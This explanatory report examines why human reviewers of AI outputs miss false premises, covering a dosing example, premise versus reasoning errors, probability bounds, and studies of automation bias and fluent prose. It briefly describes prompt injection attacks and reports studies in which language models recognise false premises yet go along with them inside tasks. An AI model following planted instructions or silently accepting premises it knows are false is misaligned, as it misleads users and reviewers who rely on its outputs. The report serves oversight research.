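# Why reviewers miss false premises in well-argued AI outputs

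## What it means to review an AI output, and where false premises come from

To review an AI output is to decide whether to accept, correct or reject it before anyone acts on it. The reviewer may be a pharmacist checking a computed dose, a lawyer checking a drafted brief, or an engineer checking a proposed change to a program. Organisations rely on reviewers because AI systems still make mistakes, some of them hard to see. An AI system can start from a wrong number or a misread document, reason correctly from it, and produce a clear, well-argued, wrong result. Researchers disagree about why reviewers accept such results. Some blame deference to machines, some blame polished writing that reviewers mistake for evidence, and some point out that reviewers often cannot check what the AI started from. Others doubt that the problem has much to do with AI, since wrong information misleads people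 whoever supplies it.

### A wrong weight and a correct calculation

In a hypothetical case, a child weighs 70 lb (31.8 kg), but someone at the clinic types 70 into a field that expects kilograms. A doctor then asks an AI system for the dose of a drug given at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. The system reads the weight from the record, multiplies, and answers 1,050 mg, showing its working. A pharmacist reviews the answer by redoing the arithmetic, gets 1,050 mg again, and approves it. The correct dose is 15 × 31.8 = 477 mg, less than half the approved amount.

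The pharmacist did check, and what she checked was correct. The one wrong number came from a record she had no particular reason to doubt. To catch the mistake, she would have had to look outside the output by weighing the child, asking a parent, or considering whether 70 kg was likely for a child of that age.

Hospitals worry about this mix-up. *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, which describes dosing software for children, warns of "a culture that thinks in pounds but doses in kilograms". The software's designers wanted alerts for implausibly low or high weights, but these were hard to set because the hospital treated many children whose illnesses had kept their weight extremely low, and a growing number who were obese, so an unusual weight was often correct. Staff also pay less attention to alerts that go off too often. The harm from wrong weights is harder to estimate,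 but *A validation of newly developed weight estimating tape for Korean pediatric patients* cites earlier studies that put weight-related errors at more than 30% of dosing errors in children.

### Premise errors and reasoning errors

Logicians have had words for the pharmacist's predicament for a long time. An argument starts from premises and moves by inference to a conclusion. Written out, the dose argument is short:

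- The child weighs 70 kg.
- The right dose is 15 mg for each kilogram of body weight.
- Therefore the right dose is 1,050 mg.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines an argument as valid if and only if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Validity concerns the link between premises and conclusion, so an argument can be valid even when every premise is false. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true. The dose argument is valid but unsound because it uses the wrong weight. Redoing the arithmetic tests whether the argument is valid, but it will not reveal that the weight is wrong.

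A premise error is a false or missing premise, however good the reasoning that follows. A reasoning error is a step that does not follow from what came before it. If the record had listed the correct weight and the AI had written 15 × 31.8 = 747, it would have made a reasoning error, which a pharmacist with a calculator would find in seconds.

A premise error can also be a missing premise. Suppose the output uses the child's correct weight and multiplies correctly, but the child's kidneys work poorly, so the dose should be lower. If the output never mentions kidneys, its recommendation is wrong, but the reviewer may find no false statement among the reasons given for it.

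Researchers who grade the reasoning of language models now often score premises and inferences separately. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, scores "premise fidelity" and "inference validity", and finds that smaller models generally do badly on both. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) classified the errors five models made on 175 multiple-choice questions about American civil procedure. The best of the five, GPT-4o, picked the right answer 73.7% of the time, but only 44.5% of its answers were both right and free of errors in their premises. In nearly three cases out of ten, it reached the right answer with at least one faulty premise. These are old models, and GPT-4o labelled the errors, including its own, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, a reviewer can't assume that the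 premises behind a right answer are true, and someone may reuse a false one in a case where it leads to a wrong answer.

Premise errors and reasoning errors are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Mishra and colleagues argue that when correct premises lead to a wrong conclusion, the premises are incomplete, because one that would have blocked the mistake is missing. Any bad step also becomes valid if the false rule behind it is added to the premises. Mishra and colleagues' category of premise-level "misinterpretation" includes applying a legal rule incorrectly, which many people would call bad reasoning. Their "soundness score" is the share of premises without errors, which is not what logicians mean by sound. Two studies may therefore count different things as "premise errors", so a comparison has to start from what each set of researchers labelled.

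### Where false premises enter

Some false premises come from the AI itself, when it misreads a document or makes something up. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents and a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that no airline policy contained. It classes these as hallucinations, separate from basic reasoning failures such as botched calculations. A reviewer who has the source can find a misreading or an invention by comparing the output with it.

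Comparing an output with the record fails to catch an error that was in the input before the AI began. If the record wrongly lists a weight as 70 kg and the output repeats it, the two agree. Such corrupted inputs, whether accidental or deliberate, are the harder part of the problem. Some technical scores also fail to detect them. Premise fidelity in *Beyond Surface Forms*, for example, concerns whether a model's reasoning keeps to the premises it received or distorts and invents them, so a system would not score lower for faithfully copying the wrong weight.

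Records, such as the weight field, are the most familiar source of false premises. Retrieved documents are another. Developers often connect a language model to a database or the web so that it can look things up, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a way to reduce hallucinations and keep answers current. This works only as far as the documents are correct and current. They also note that some problems, including reliance on outdated information, may show up only in real use, after pre-release testing. Someone may also plant a fault in a source on purpose. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a website or database, and an AI agent that reads them may follow them against its user's wishes. Bengio and colleagues consider these attacks particularly hard to defend against because they arrive in material that neither the user nor the developer controls.

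Tool results are another source of false premises. An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as writing text, and much of what it acts on comes from other software, such as a calculator, a search function, or a hospital database that returns the number 70 with no unit. There is little evidence about this source. Most of the tool-use failures that Bengio and colleagues list are the agent's own errors, such as sending a user's private image to an outside service, rather than wrong values returned by a tool. They do warn that agents that use the same tools may fail together, which would matter to anyone who treats agreement between agents as a check.

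A false premise can also come from earlier in the same run. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines terms for this. The premises of a step in a worked solution are the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. A step that contains a miscalculation or a contradiction is a "native error". A step that follows correctly from earlier steps, at least one of which is wrong, is an "accumulation error". Suppose the record had correctly shown 70 lb and the AI had converted this to 38.1 kg, then multiplied by 15 to get 571.5 mg. The conversion is a native error, and the multiplication is an accumulation error because it is done correctly but uses the wrong weight.

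Whether the pharmacist faces a reasoning error or a premise error in that case depends on how much of the run she sees. She can redo the conversion if it is in front of her, but if she sees only a summary that begins "for a child of 38.1 kg", the AI's earlier mistake has become a premise. Long agent runs produce many such handovers, as do systems in which a lead agent splits a job among several others and assembles their answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can spread from agent to agent in such systems, though they add that evidence from deployed systems remains limited. Mukherjee and colleagues' terms don't cover a mistake in the question itself, because their premises are all earlier steps in the chain. By their definitions, every step in the original dose example, with 70 kg in the record, would count as correct.

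The last source of false premises is the person who asks. A doctor may type the wrong weight into her request, and the AI may not object even if it could recognise the claim as false. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. They wrote 300 false premises across 21 subject areas and gave each to eight models, both alone and inside an ordinary work request with a task background, a required format and an instruction that discouraged unsolicited commentary. The models corrected most of the claims when they appeared alone, but often didn't when they were part of a task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims in isolation and 10.0% inside a task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99.0% to 68.3%. The researchers' main measure, the share of premises that a model corrected in isolation but went along with inside a task, ranged from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus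 to 90% for GPT-5.1.

Two features of the set-up probably raise those rates. The instruction against commentary gave the models a reason not to point out the false premise, so the test partly measured obedience. Chen and colleagues also prepared up to ten framings of each premise, and the median number of tries before a model complied was between one and four, which suggests that a single request would produce lower rates. Still, "just write the order, no explanations" is a normal request from a busy person at work.

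Chen and colleagues also looked inside one of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, using 134 false premises that it had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted within a task. The model's internal representation of the false claim was almost identical in the two settings, as was how statistically unexpected it found the claim's wording. They conclude that the model registers the error and fails to act on it. "Registers" may be a little strong, since the measurements show that the task left the model's processing of the claim nearly unchanged. But when the researchers adjusted the model's internal state towards correction, its correction rate rose from 0% to 58.2%, so it evidently had the means to correct many of these claims. For a reviewer, an AI's silence about a premise is therefore weak evidence that the premise is true.

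### How small doubts add up

The dose argument has two premises. A market forecast or a legal opinion may have dozens, each of which looks safe. There is an exact result about how far the doubts can accumulate, usually credited to the philosopher Ernest Adams, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its first proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966. Define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. In 1975 Adams and Levine stated the result as an elementary theorem (they wrote "deductively sound" where most logicians now write "valid"): the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. In symbols, for premises P₁ to Pₙ and conclusion C:

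U(C) ≤ U(P₁) + U(P₂) + … + U(Pₙ)

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the conclusion is no more likely to be false than at least one of the premises is. The probability that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false.

Suppose a valid argument has ten premises, each 98% likely to be true. Each premise has an uncertainty of 2%, which adds up to 20%, so the conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 80% likely. A reviewer could reasonably accept every premise, confirm every inference, and still approve a conclusion that has as much as a 20% chance of being wrong.

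The 80% is a worst case, reached only if no two premises ever fail together and every failure makes the conclusion false. If the ten premises fail independently, the chance that all of them hold is 0.98^10, or about 82%. If all ten come from one record that is either wholly right or wholly wrong, the chance is 98%. A conclusion can also be true by accident when a premise is false, as the legal questions showed. The bound shows that flawless reasoning from nearly certain premises need not give a nearly certain conclusion.

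Adams later tightened the bound for arguments with more premises than they need. A premise that is irrelevant to the conclusion drops out of the sum, and premises that back each other up count for less. Suppose a nurse should withhold a drug if the child is allergic to it or has already had the day's maximum. The chart shows both, and each entry has a 10% chance of being wrong. The simple sum puts the limit on the decision's uncertainty at 20%. Since either entry would be enough, each gets a weight of one half, and the limit falls to 10%. A second premise therefore adds to the risk when the conclusion also depends on it, but not when it is a separate reason for the same conclusion.

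### Catch rates and an error budget

Measuring how well reviewers do requires two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers flag or correct, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that they flag. Either number alone is easy to improve. For example, a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but also flags every sound output.

The pair comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as this kind of task. The first question is whether the overseer has access to the cues to a problem, and the second is whether the overseer can notice them. The pharmacist could see well enough to notice the cue but had no access to it, because it was on the scale in another room.

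*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "false alarm" in nearly the opposite sense from this report. Its "false alarm rate" is the probability that a person accepts incorrect AI advice, counting only cases where the person had at first disagreed with the AI, so a false alarm in that paper is a wrong output that the person accepted.

An error budget with invented figures shows why it matters to distinguish premise errors from reasoning errors. An AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 40 contain a premise error, another 40 contain a reasoning error, and 920 are sound. Reviewers catch 30% of the premise errors and 60% of the reasoning errors, so they approve 44 flawed outputs, 28 with premise errors and 16 with reasoning errors. The table repeats the calculation under three changes.

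| Situation | Premise errors left | Reasoning errors left | Total left | Premise errors as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 28 | 16 | 44 | 64% |
| AI makes half as many reasoning errors | 28 | 8 | 36 | 78% |
| AI makes no reasoning errors | 28 | 0 | 28 | 100% |
| Reviewers catch 60% of premise errors | 16 | 16 | 32 | 50% |

If the AI made half as many reasoning errors, reviewers would approve only eight fewer bad outputs, and 28 of the remaining 36 would have premise errors. On these numbers, it would help more if reviewers caught premise errors at the same rate as reasoning errors.

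The budget rests on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the number of premise errors stays constant as reasoning improves. Better models also misread and invent less (Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations have generally become less likely), so the part of the 40 that the AI causes should shrink too. The part that comes from mistyped weights and outdated documents will not shrink unless the AI learns to spot and report them. The second assumption is the gap between 30% and 60%, which is plausible given what happened to the pharmacist, but only experiments with real reviewers can settle whether it holds.

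False alarms should be counted too. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of the 920 sound outputs, they raise 46 false alarms while catching 36 errors, so more than half of their flags are mistaken. The catch rate can also rise without reviewers getting better at telling sound outputs from faulty ones. In the standard signal detection model, which assumes that sound and faulty outputs vary to the same degree, a reviewer who catches 30% of premise errors at a 5% false alarm rate could catch 60% just by becoming more suspicious. The false alarm rate would rise to about 19%, or nearly 180 sound outputs wrongly flagged. If a training course or a warning label doubles the catch rate, one therefore needs the false alarm rate to tell whether it improved reviewers' judgement or only made them more suspicious.

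### Who relies on human review

Much emerging AI law relies on people to catch AI mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already require some human involvement in decisions made with AI. The European Union's AI Act is more detailed. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and in many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

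The European Commission's *Article 14* page states that the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the law calls automation bias, a term from psychology. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

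None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, set new start dates for Article 14. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A dose calculator sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their makers change the design significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

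Article 14 might not have helped the pharmacist much, because she already understood what the system did, read its answer correctly, and was free to override it. The article's list does not mention comparing a system's inputs with their source, although other parts of the Act deal with data quality. It does cover awareness of her own tendency to over-rely on the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds even that duty one-sided, because the law places it on the companies that provide the systems and does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting of its use cause over-reliance.

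## The view that reviewers defer to machines and stop checking

One explanation for missed errors is that people stop checking once a machine has given them an answer. Psychologists developed this explanation in the 1990s while studying airline pilots. They called the tendency automation bias, a term the EU's AI Act now uses. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it by the errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

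Someone makes a commission error by following wrong automated advice when other available information contradicts it, and an omission error by failing to act because the system raised no alert. Suppose the pharmacist's screen showed the child's age, which made a weight of 70 kg implausible. She made a commission error if she approved 1,050 mg because the software recommended it, and an omission error if she approved it because the software, which normally flags overdoses, flagged nothing.

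### Pilots and false alarms

Early experiments gave pilots in a simulator incorrect automated advice while their instruments showed correct readings. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire. An automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did. Only 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

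Another set of trials used simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the experimenters programmed the alerting system to announce a nonexistent engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of engine fire were available. The magazine suggests that self-doubt may explain this as well as misplaced faith does, since a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume he missed something before he suspects the software.

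Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for any organisation that relies on reviewers to report whether they checked. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

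*Automation* reports an experiment that tested whether the pilots would have missed the same things without automation, by comparing performance on the same events with and without a decision aid. The aid caused the omission errors, which people without it did not make in the same way. It also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Both results recur in nearly everything published since, which is why simply removing the automation can't fix automation bias.

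### Effort, trust and attention

To explain why trained pilots would ignore five other indicators, Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that people save effort where they can and that a machine's answer gives them a convenient excuse to stop. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in Skitka's data, a belief in the superior judgement of computers was only weakly related to commission errors. In Skitka's earlier experiments, where all the relevant data were easy to reach, the same belief had strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice. She interpreted this to mean that trust matters most when the contrary evidence is in plain view, while effort and vigilance matter more when people have to look for it. Reviewers of AI outputs usually have to open a source document to check a premise, so effort may be the larger part of the problem for them.

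In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked automation bias to an older idea, complacency, and gave attention a central role in both. Complacency means that people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine does a task than when they do it by hand. An operator with several jobs at once has to divide her attention, and she gives less of it to the job that the machine seems to be doing well. This doesn't require laziness. If the machine has been right hundreds of times, looking elsewhere is a reasonable use of limited time, but it is also how she misses the rare failure. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to too much trust in the system, whether or not the operator is aware of it. They expected the bias to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action, as a dose calculator does, and when it doesn't indicate how confident it is in each case.

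Later medical evidence suggests that automation bias doesn't require competing tasks. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found it in single-task work too, such as reading scans for cancer and interpreting heart traces. Lyell and colleagues also gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. When its advice was wrong, commission errors in the simpler cases rose by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3%, compared with students who had no advice. The researchers attribute this partly to students looking up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

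### Radiologists and pathologists

The best-known medical demonstration came in 2023, when Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and 12 of 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

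| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could check each suggestion against the mammogram in front of them, but even the very experienced got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The higher figure in each row comes from images with a correct suggestion rather than no suggestion, so each gap combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. An error rate of 30% is also much higher than a hospital would tolerate in a real system. The experiment is three years old, and its suggestions were categories with no argument attached, so it provides little evidence of how a written justification would have changed the result.

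A more recent study of pathologists used a real AI system and found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with the AI's estimate on screen. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

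In 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts switched to its side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues call those 38 cases, about 7% of all the estimates, automation bias. That total includes estimates where the AI was right, so the rate of harmful switches was higher when the AI was wrong. Nobody repeated the task without AI, and visual estimates vary from one day to the next, so some of the 38 might have happened anyway.

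Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a person's own estimate. They modelled each final answer as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's:

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

Under the model, if an expert first said 20% and the AI said 40%, the expert's final answer would move roughly halfway towards 40%. A 10-second countdown raised the weight of the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48. The countdown didn't make harmful switches more frequent, but the final answers after those switches were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it, compared with 19 without it.

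A weight near one half can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates is often the best way to combine them, and the experts' average error fell when they had the AI. They gave the AI less weight when its estimates were poor, though they still moved towards them. Rosbach and colleagues describe the experts as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessments. Specialists doing a familiar task evidently don't accept an AI's estimate without question.

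### Checking numbers that an AI extracted

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to everyday review. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to imitate mistakes that language models make. Figures like these become premises in later work, such as a comparison of two companies' emissions, so a reviewer who misses a wrong one carries that error into the later work.

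Each person checked ten tables. Beck and colleagues varied three things at random:

- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- People who flagged a figure either had to type in the correct one or could simply move on.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. People who started with three wrong figures in a row were about as trusting afterwards as people who started with three right ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers adjust their trust to a system's record. The bonus also made no meaningful difference, but a small prize that only one in ten people will win is a weak test of motivation.

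When people had to type a correction for each figure they flagged, they flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. They also raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy rose slightly, from 66% to 68%, though this gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without changing how well they could tell right figures from wrong ones. This is still a bad trade for an organisation that mainly fears missed errors. It is also a common one, since many review systems let a reviewer approve with one click but ask for a written reason to reject.

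Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical participants caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall than those who liked AI, but they also raised more false alarms. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which gave suspicious people an advantage they wouldn't have in a job where one figure in fifty is wrong. Attitudes also weren't randomly assigned, so the sceptics may have had other traits that made them better checkers.

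The experiment shows which reviewers missed more errors, and under what conditions. It doesn't show how many errors they missed because the figure came from a machine, since no group worked without AI suggestions.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include people working alone. Their 1,372 participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short explanation.

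In the first experiment, people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with AI access got 71.0% right when the chatbot's answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they opened it and the chatbot's answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

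Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting the AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately delegating a task, as one does with a calculator. The 79.8% figure overstates how much people surrendered, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of harm, and it includes the puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

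In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit made everyone less accurate but didn't reliably change how well people distinguished good advice from bad. In the third, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong AI answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. Shaw and Nave only tested payment and feedback together, so either could have caused the difference.

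The package also made people much better at the puzzles without AI, raising their accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Compared with working alone, a wrong AI therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points under ordinary conditions and about 19 points with payment and feedback. The difference between those gaps could easily be chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without AI. But there is no sign that the incentives made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. People seem to have thought harder in general, and so spotted more of the wrong answers.

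The experiments are indirect evidence about false premises. The puzzles stated all the facts correctly, and the chatbot's answers did not follow from them, so the errors participants missed were in the reasoning. Participants could have caught every mistake by working the problem out, but a reviewer whose source is wrong can't catch the error that way.

### Weak and strong automation bias

"Deferring to the machine" covers two different failures. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when someone follows an automated cue without consulting contrary evidence within reach, and strong automation bias when someone follows the cue after attending to that evidence. The medical students who looked up less information showed weak bias. Their example of strong bias is the operators of the US Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq War, who followed its classifications although they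 had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members.

Failing to check a source and deferring to the AI after checking it call for different remedies. A procedure that makes reviewers open the source might help a reviewer who never does, but it won't help one who opens it, sees a different number, and decides that the AI probably knows best.

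Strong and weak bias are hard to tell apart in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the pathologists' 38 harmful switches as strong bias, because the experts had already reached the right judgement and gave it up. But they had reached it at least two weeks earlier, and the data can't show whether they made a fresh estimate the second time, when the AI's number was on the screen. Some may have estimated again and overruled themselves, while others may have glanced at the number and barely studied the image, which would be weak bias.

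Strong bias may not be a bias at all, since deferring to a machine looks rational when someone is unsure of her own judgement and the machine is usually better. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what a system can do, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but defers to an AI that rates the applicant high-risk, even though he knows that its training data contained few people with similarly irregular incomes. The officer has a specific reason to distrust the AI in this case, and his general good experience with it doesn't remove that reason.

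The reply works for the loan officer, but most reviewers have no such warning. The pathologists did better on average by listening to the AI, and picking out the cases where it misled them doesn't show they should have known. Better evidence for strong bias comes from a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which players decided whether to cooperate with a partner whose past choices they had seen. Among players who had just judged the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when an AI advised it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

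### Harsh marks and lenient marks

If people simply trusted machines more, an AI label should make any wrong output harder to correct, but Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found a more complicated pattern in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had. Some saw work that deserved an 8, which made the mark too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, which made it too lenient. The teachers also had a list of which of the student's five answers were right, so they could easily work out the fair mark.

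When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the fair mark than teachers who believed it came from a colleague. The label made no detectable difference when the mark was too lenient, but that estimate is imprecise and on its own would not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analysed the harsh and lenient marks together, however, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

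They suggest that teachers give a harsh AI more credit because strictness looks like competence. The evidence for this is shaky. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague whether the marks were harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller for harsh marks. They also gave these ratings after deciding on a grade.

The AI label added only about 0.2 points to the teachers' average error, on a task where the right answer was nearly spelled out. A teacher who left a harsh 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. Teachers ended up 1.39 points away on average when the suggested mark carried a colleague's name, and 1.59 when it carried an AI's. That is a raw gap of 14%, and the 22% comes from a model that adjusts for differences between teachers. Most of the error was therefore present without the AI label, though some of it may reflect how these teachers grade in general,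 since there was no group without a suggested mark. The deference view fits this result only in a more modest form, in which some people give some machine outputs slightly more benefit of the doubt than they would give a colleague's.

### When no instrument disagrees

Another difficulty is that the reviewers in these studies all had correct information to check against, and the question was whether they would use it. In the cockpit experiments, a pilot who looked at the other indicators, which were correct, would have found no fire. The radiologists had the mammogram, Beck's participants had the table, and the teachers had the list of right and wrong answers.

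This is partly a matter of definition. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that automation bias requires accessible contrary evidence, meaning information that a person with the right expertise could recognise as contradicting the machine if she made the effort. Evidence that would be unreasonably hard to obtain doesn't count. By this standard, a pilot who follows a wrong instruction despite a visible discrepancy shows bias, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. If the record says 70 kg, the child has gone home, and the clinic treats many heavy children, the pharmacist who approves the dose probably isn't showing bias either. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* similarly contrasts the pilot, who can cross-check instruments, with the user of an AI whose mistake leaves no obvious trace, so that nothing prompts her to review it.

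In Beck and colleagues' study, reviewers' success at catching errors depended heavily on what they could recognise, even when the evidence was on the page. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. A general habit of deference can't explain this difference of about 50 points, because the same people were checking the same supposed AI in the same session.

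The evidence for deference is therefore strongest where a reviewer could have found the error by looking, such as when an AI misreads a document she has open. It is much weaker for corrupted inputs. A more vigilant pharmacist would have checked the child's record and found the same 70 the AI had used.

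## The view that polished writing passes for evidence of truth

Deference can explain why someone follows a bare answer, such as the category the radiologists saw beside each mammogram. But most AI systems now also write fluent prose. Another explanation for missed errors is that the prose itself makes readers less careful, because they take clear, orderly writing as a sign that the facts are right. A human author's text could have the same effect, so this explanation doesn't require any special trust in machines.

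If polish misleads reviewers, they should miss the same mistake more often in an elegant AI answer than in a clumsy one. If they miss mistakes because they defer to machines, the quality of the writing should make little difference.

### From easy reading to belief

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for the ease with which people take in information. It depends on print, wording and order, and on whether someone has met the statement before. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, drew on earlier experiments to explain how ease could turn into belief:

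1. Familiar material is usually easy to process, so people take ease as a sign that they have met a statement before, even when it only comes from a clear typeface.
2. If a statement seems familiar, people assume that many others believe it, and they treat wide agreement as a reason to think it true.
3. Once a statement seems true, people examine it less closely.
4. The thoughts it prompts also come easily, which makes people more confident in them and less likely to reconsider.

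The evidence for the first two steps includes the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more after repeated exposure to it, which researchers at Villanova and Temple universities identified in 1977. Making a statement easier to process has a similar effect, even without repetition. In 1999 Reber and Schwarz found that people more often accepted statements about the locations of little-known cities when the colour of the print made the statements easy to read. Other researchers found that people rated "woes unite foes" as truer than a version that meant the same but didn't rhyme.

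A feeling of understanding can also mislead people. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. Suppose the pharmacist reads, "At 70 kg, a dose of 15 mg/kg comes to 1,050 mg." She follows it at once, which can feel much like having checked it. But she has understood only how the dose depends on the weight, and she still doesn't know whether the weight is right.

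### The Moses illusion

To study how people overlook false premises, psychologists have used a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. The usual answer is "two", even from people who know that the ark was Noah's. The question's premise, that Moses took the animals, is false, but "two" would be correct if it were true.

Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people still gave the tempting answer to 52.3% of the faulty questions, despite knowing the relevant facts.

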